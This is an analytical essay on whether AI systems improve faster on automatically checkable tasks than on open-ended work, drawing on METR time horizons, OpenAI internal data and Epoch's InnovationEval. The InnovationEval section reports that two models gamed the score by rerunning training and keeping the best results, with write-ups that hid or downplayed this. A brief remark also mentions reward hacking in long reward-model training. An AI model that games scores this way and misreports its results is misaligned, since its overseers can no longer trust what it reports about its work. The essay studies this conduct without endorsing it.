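*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a review by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based mainly on expert interviews, is now partly out of date. Most of the experts interviewed considered AI's failure to generate original scientific insights a major shortcoming. These results show that AI no longer has this shortcoming in mathematics, the field where checking is strictest, but they don't show whether it remains in other fields.

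Strict checking helps after training as well as during it. If one attempt in a thousand contains a correct proof, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one, and a proof checker can find it. Someone with 5,000 drafts of a novel has no comparable way to find the best one. A judge model could rank them, but choosing the top score among thousands also selects for the judge's errors, as Gao and colleagues found with best-of-n sampling. Checkable tasks would therefore keep part of their advantage even if models were trained equally well on both kinds of task.

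The two companies disclose little about their rewards, so the proofs don't show how much of the models' skill came from training on checkable problems. Checkable problems can also be hard to solve. P versus NP, the best-known question in the theory of computation, remains open, though a proof either way would be as checkable as the refutation in October.

### METR's time horizons and two tests of judgment

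METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of progress on long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR updated its evidence in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

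*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year. AISI's review cites an older doubling time of seven months, which would give only 3.3-fold growth per year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate could still be biased if METR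 recruited stronger people for harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The analyst lacked the data to test for this.

Skill can also improve unevenly while the doubling time of AI time horizons stays steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If both increases take equally long, skill is improving faster during the second.

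METR's update also included tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR described the models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being one the researchers would adopt. METR's grades are more informative for this question because they show a change over time.

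In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task tests judging rather than producing work, so it is directly relevant to whether models can grade open-ended responses in training.

Both tasks show that models are worse at judgment, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. On evaluation design, models went from clear failure to a borderline pass in a year. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, because either a twofold or a tenfold improvement could have produced that change.

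### Research tasks inside AI companies

Data from AI companies' own staff show how agents perform on work that nobody selected for a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

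OpenAI's November report has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites some of its figures: agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). September's tasks of several days were evidently examples of what agents can do sometimes but not reliably.

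The contrast between the last two figures doesn't fit a simple version of verifier's law. Tests can measure whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, yet agents did badly on it, probably because the code is difficult. Verifier's law doesn't account for differences in difficulty among solvable tasks. A fair comparison of checkable and open-ended work would have to match tasks by difficulty.

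OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which Newsroom America describes as easier and more verifiable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of this gap from data published by OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google (about six hours) and 33 times longer for OpenAI (about nine hours).

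The choice of an 80% success rate affects the gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably near that length. METR's figure of a working week is then only 10 to 20 times longer. Real work also includes requests that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing access or vague instructions. If 15% of requests fail this way, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which may restrict it to very short tasks.

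Naam's estimates for METR's chart are also conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes many benchmarks in one number. They rely on this number to predict the length of task a model can complete, and Ord disputes a similar assumption. A large error in the conversion would look like a large gap between benchmarks and real work.

Naam's evidence on growth is more important, because few other sources have any. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's measured trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, gives an increase of only 2.2 times in four months. That would not have tripled the gap even if the internal horizon had not grown at all, so at least part of the tripling must come from forecasts that rise faster than METR's trend.

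Employees may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty, so a changing mix of tasks could hide some of the growth. Four months of data from one company suggest slower growth on real work, but they don't establish a trend.

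### An attempt to rediscover a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI experiment that tests a whole research project. An agent must invent a training technique that improves on a strong baseline. For comparison, the researchers used a human-written paper that the first two models tested had not seen. Its method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

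Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5 didn't improve on the baseline. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements outside the task's rules. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol already had access to.

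Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better scores, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This raises the reported score by chance alone. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

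A program could compute the score in this experiment, so the lack of an objective measure doesn't explain the models' failure. The score was a partial verifier because it could not establish whether the method was new or whether the improvement was real. The agents gamed it much as a policy games a reward.

Carrying out the idea was also difficult. Later models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet they still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. These models need better execution as well as better judgment.

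InnovationEval compares agents with a single paper, so other research projects may give different results. Owen and Bye's result is evidence that agents perform poorly, but they also describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

### Four explanations for the gap

Models do worse on open-ended work in most of these measurements. The cause could be the reward signal, the speed of feedback, the amount of investment or the difficulty of measuring progress, and each of these would lead to different predictions.

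| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reward signal | A better grader alone improves results | Training runs that differ only in the grader |
| Slow feedback | Slow tasks lag even when their results are objective | Tasks with clear scores but costly attempts |
| Low investment | Neglected tasks lag even when they are quick to check | Checkable tasks that developers haven't trained on |
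| Difficult measurement | The gap changes when the same people grade both kinds of work | Blind grading of several generations of models |

The evidence for the reward signal is the most direct, because researchers can change the grader alone. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this with medical questions, the policy trained with the stronger grader scored a few points higher on HealthBench. The prompts, the policy and the number of attempts were the same, so feedback speed and investment in training data can't explain the difference. But the policy was small, and a few points don't account for a thirtyfold gap in task length.

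A weak reward signal may limit how long training remains useful more than it limits the early gains. In short runs by Yin and colleagues, a neural reward model improved chat performance considerably. DeepSeek stopped using its reward models after 400 steps because longer training led to reward hacking. If this is typical, open-ended skills will improve quickly when developers introduce a new grader and then stall until they build a better one.

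InnovationEval supports the explanation based on slow feedback, because its score is objective but each attempt needs expensive training runs. AISI mentions an older example, Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Profit is as objective as a test result, but it arrives slowly and depends on many decisions. AISI notes the same problem with strategic decisions, whose consequences can be slow to appear and are hard to trace to a particular action.

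Neither the research project nor the small business isolates the effect of speed, because both also involve long sequences of actions, unexpected obstacles and unfamiliar problems. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks with the same grader, but allow one copy only a tenth as many attempts. If that copy learned far less, the result would support Patel's claim about practice, since both copies' answers would be equally easy to check.

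WeirdML V2 is the best evidence here that investment explains where AI gains concentrate, because it is checkable but outside the focus of training. AI research is evidence that investment isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it has strong reason to train its models on research judgment, yet people still choose which ideas to pursue.

The effect of investment is also hard to separate from that of checkability, because developers invest where they expect training to work. Epoch AI observes that AI companies have targeted programming and maths, and that automatic checking is easy in both. Either factor could explain faster progress in those fields. Only unusual cases, where developers neglected checkable tasks or pursued open-ended ones, help to tell the two explanations apart.

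Measurement can distort both sides of the comparison. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, so automatic scores may overstate what models can do on checkable work. Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work may therefore come from stricter grading at work, not from a difference in skill. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them.

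On open-ended tasks, the samples are small. Faisal reports that METR's new suite has few judgment tasks and that most of its human completion times are estimates. Suppose researchers accept 4 of 20 designs from one model and 8 of 20 from its successor. The success rate has doubled, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With samples this small, researchers would miss real progress of this size or a real slowdown. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed.

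Access to data is another limit. Naam drew on OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has published less detail about how its agents perform. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in November and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, but the published study was heavily redacted. A speed-up of this size wouldn't show that the agents had learned to choose good research directions, because a company can benefit greatly from agents that do the checkable parts of research.

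AISI suggests looking for official wins in competitions that can't be graded automatically, such as essay prizes. A win would be good evidence of the level a model had reached, particularly if the judges didn't know which entries came from AI. It would not show how fast models were improving. To measure that, the same judges would need to score essays from several generations of models on comparable subjects, in random order and without the models' names.
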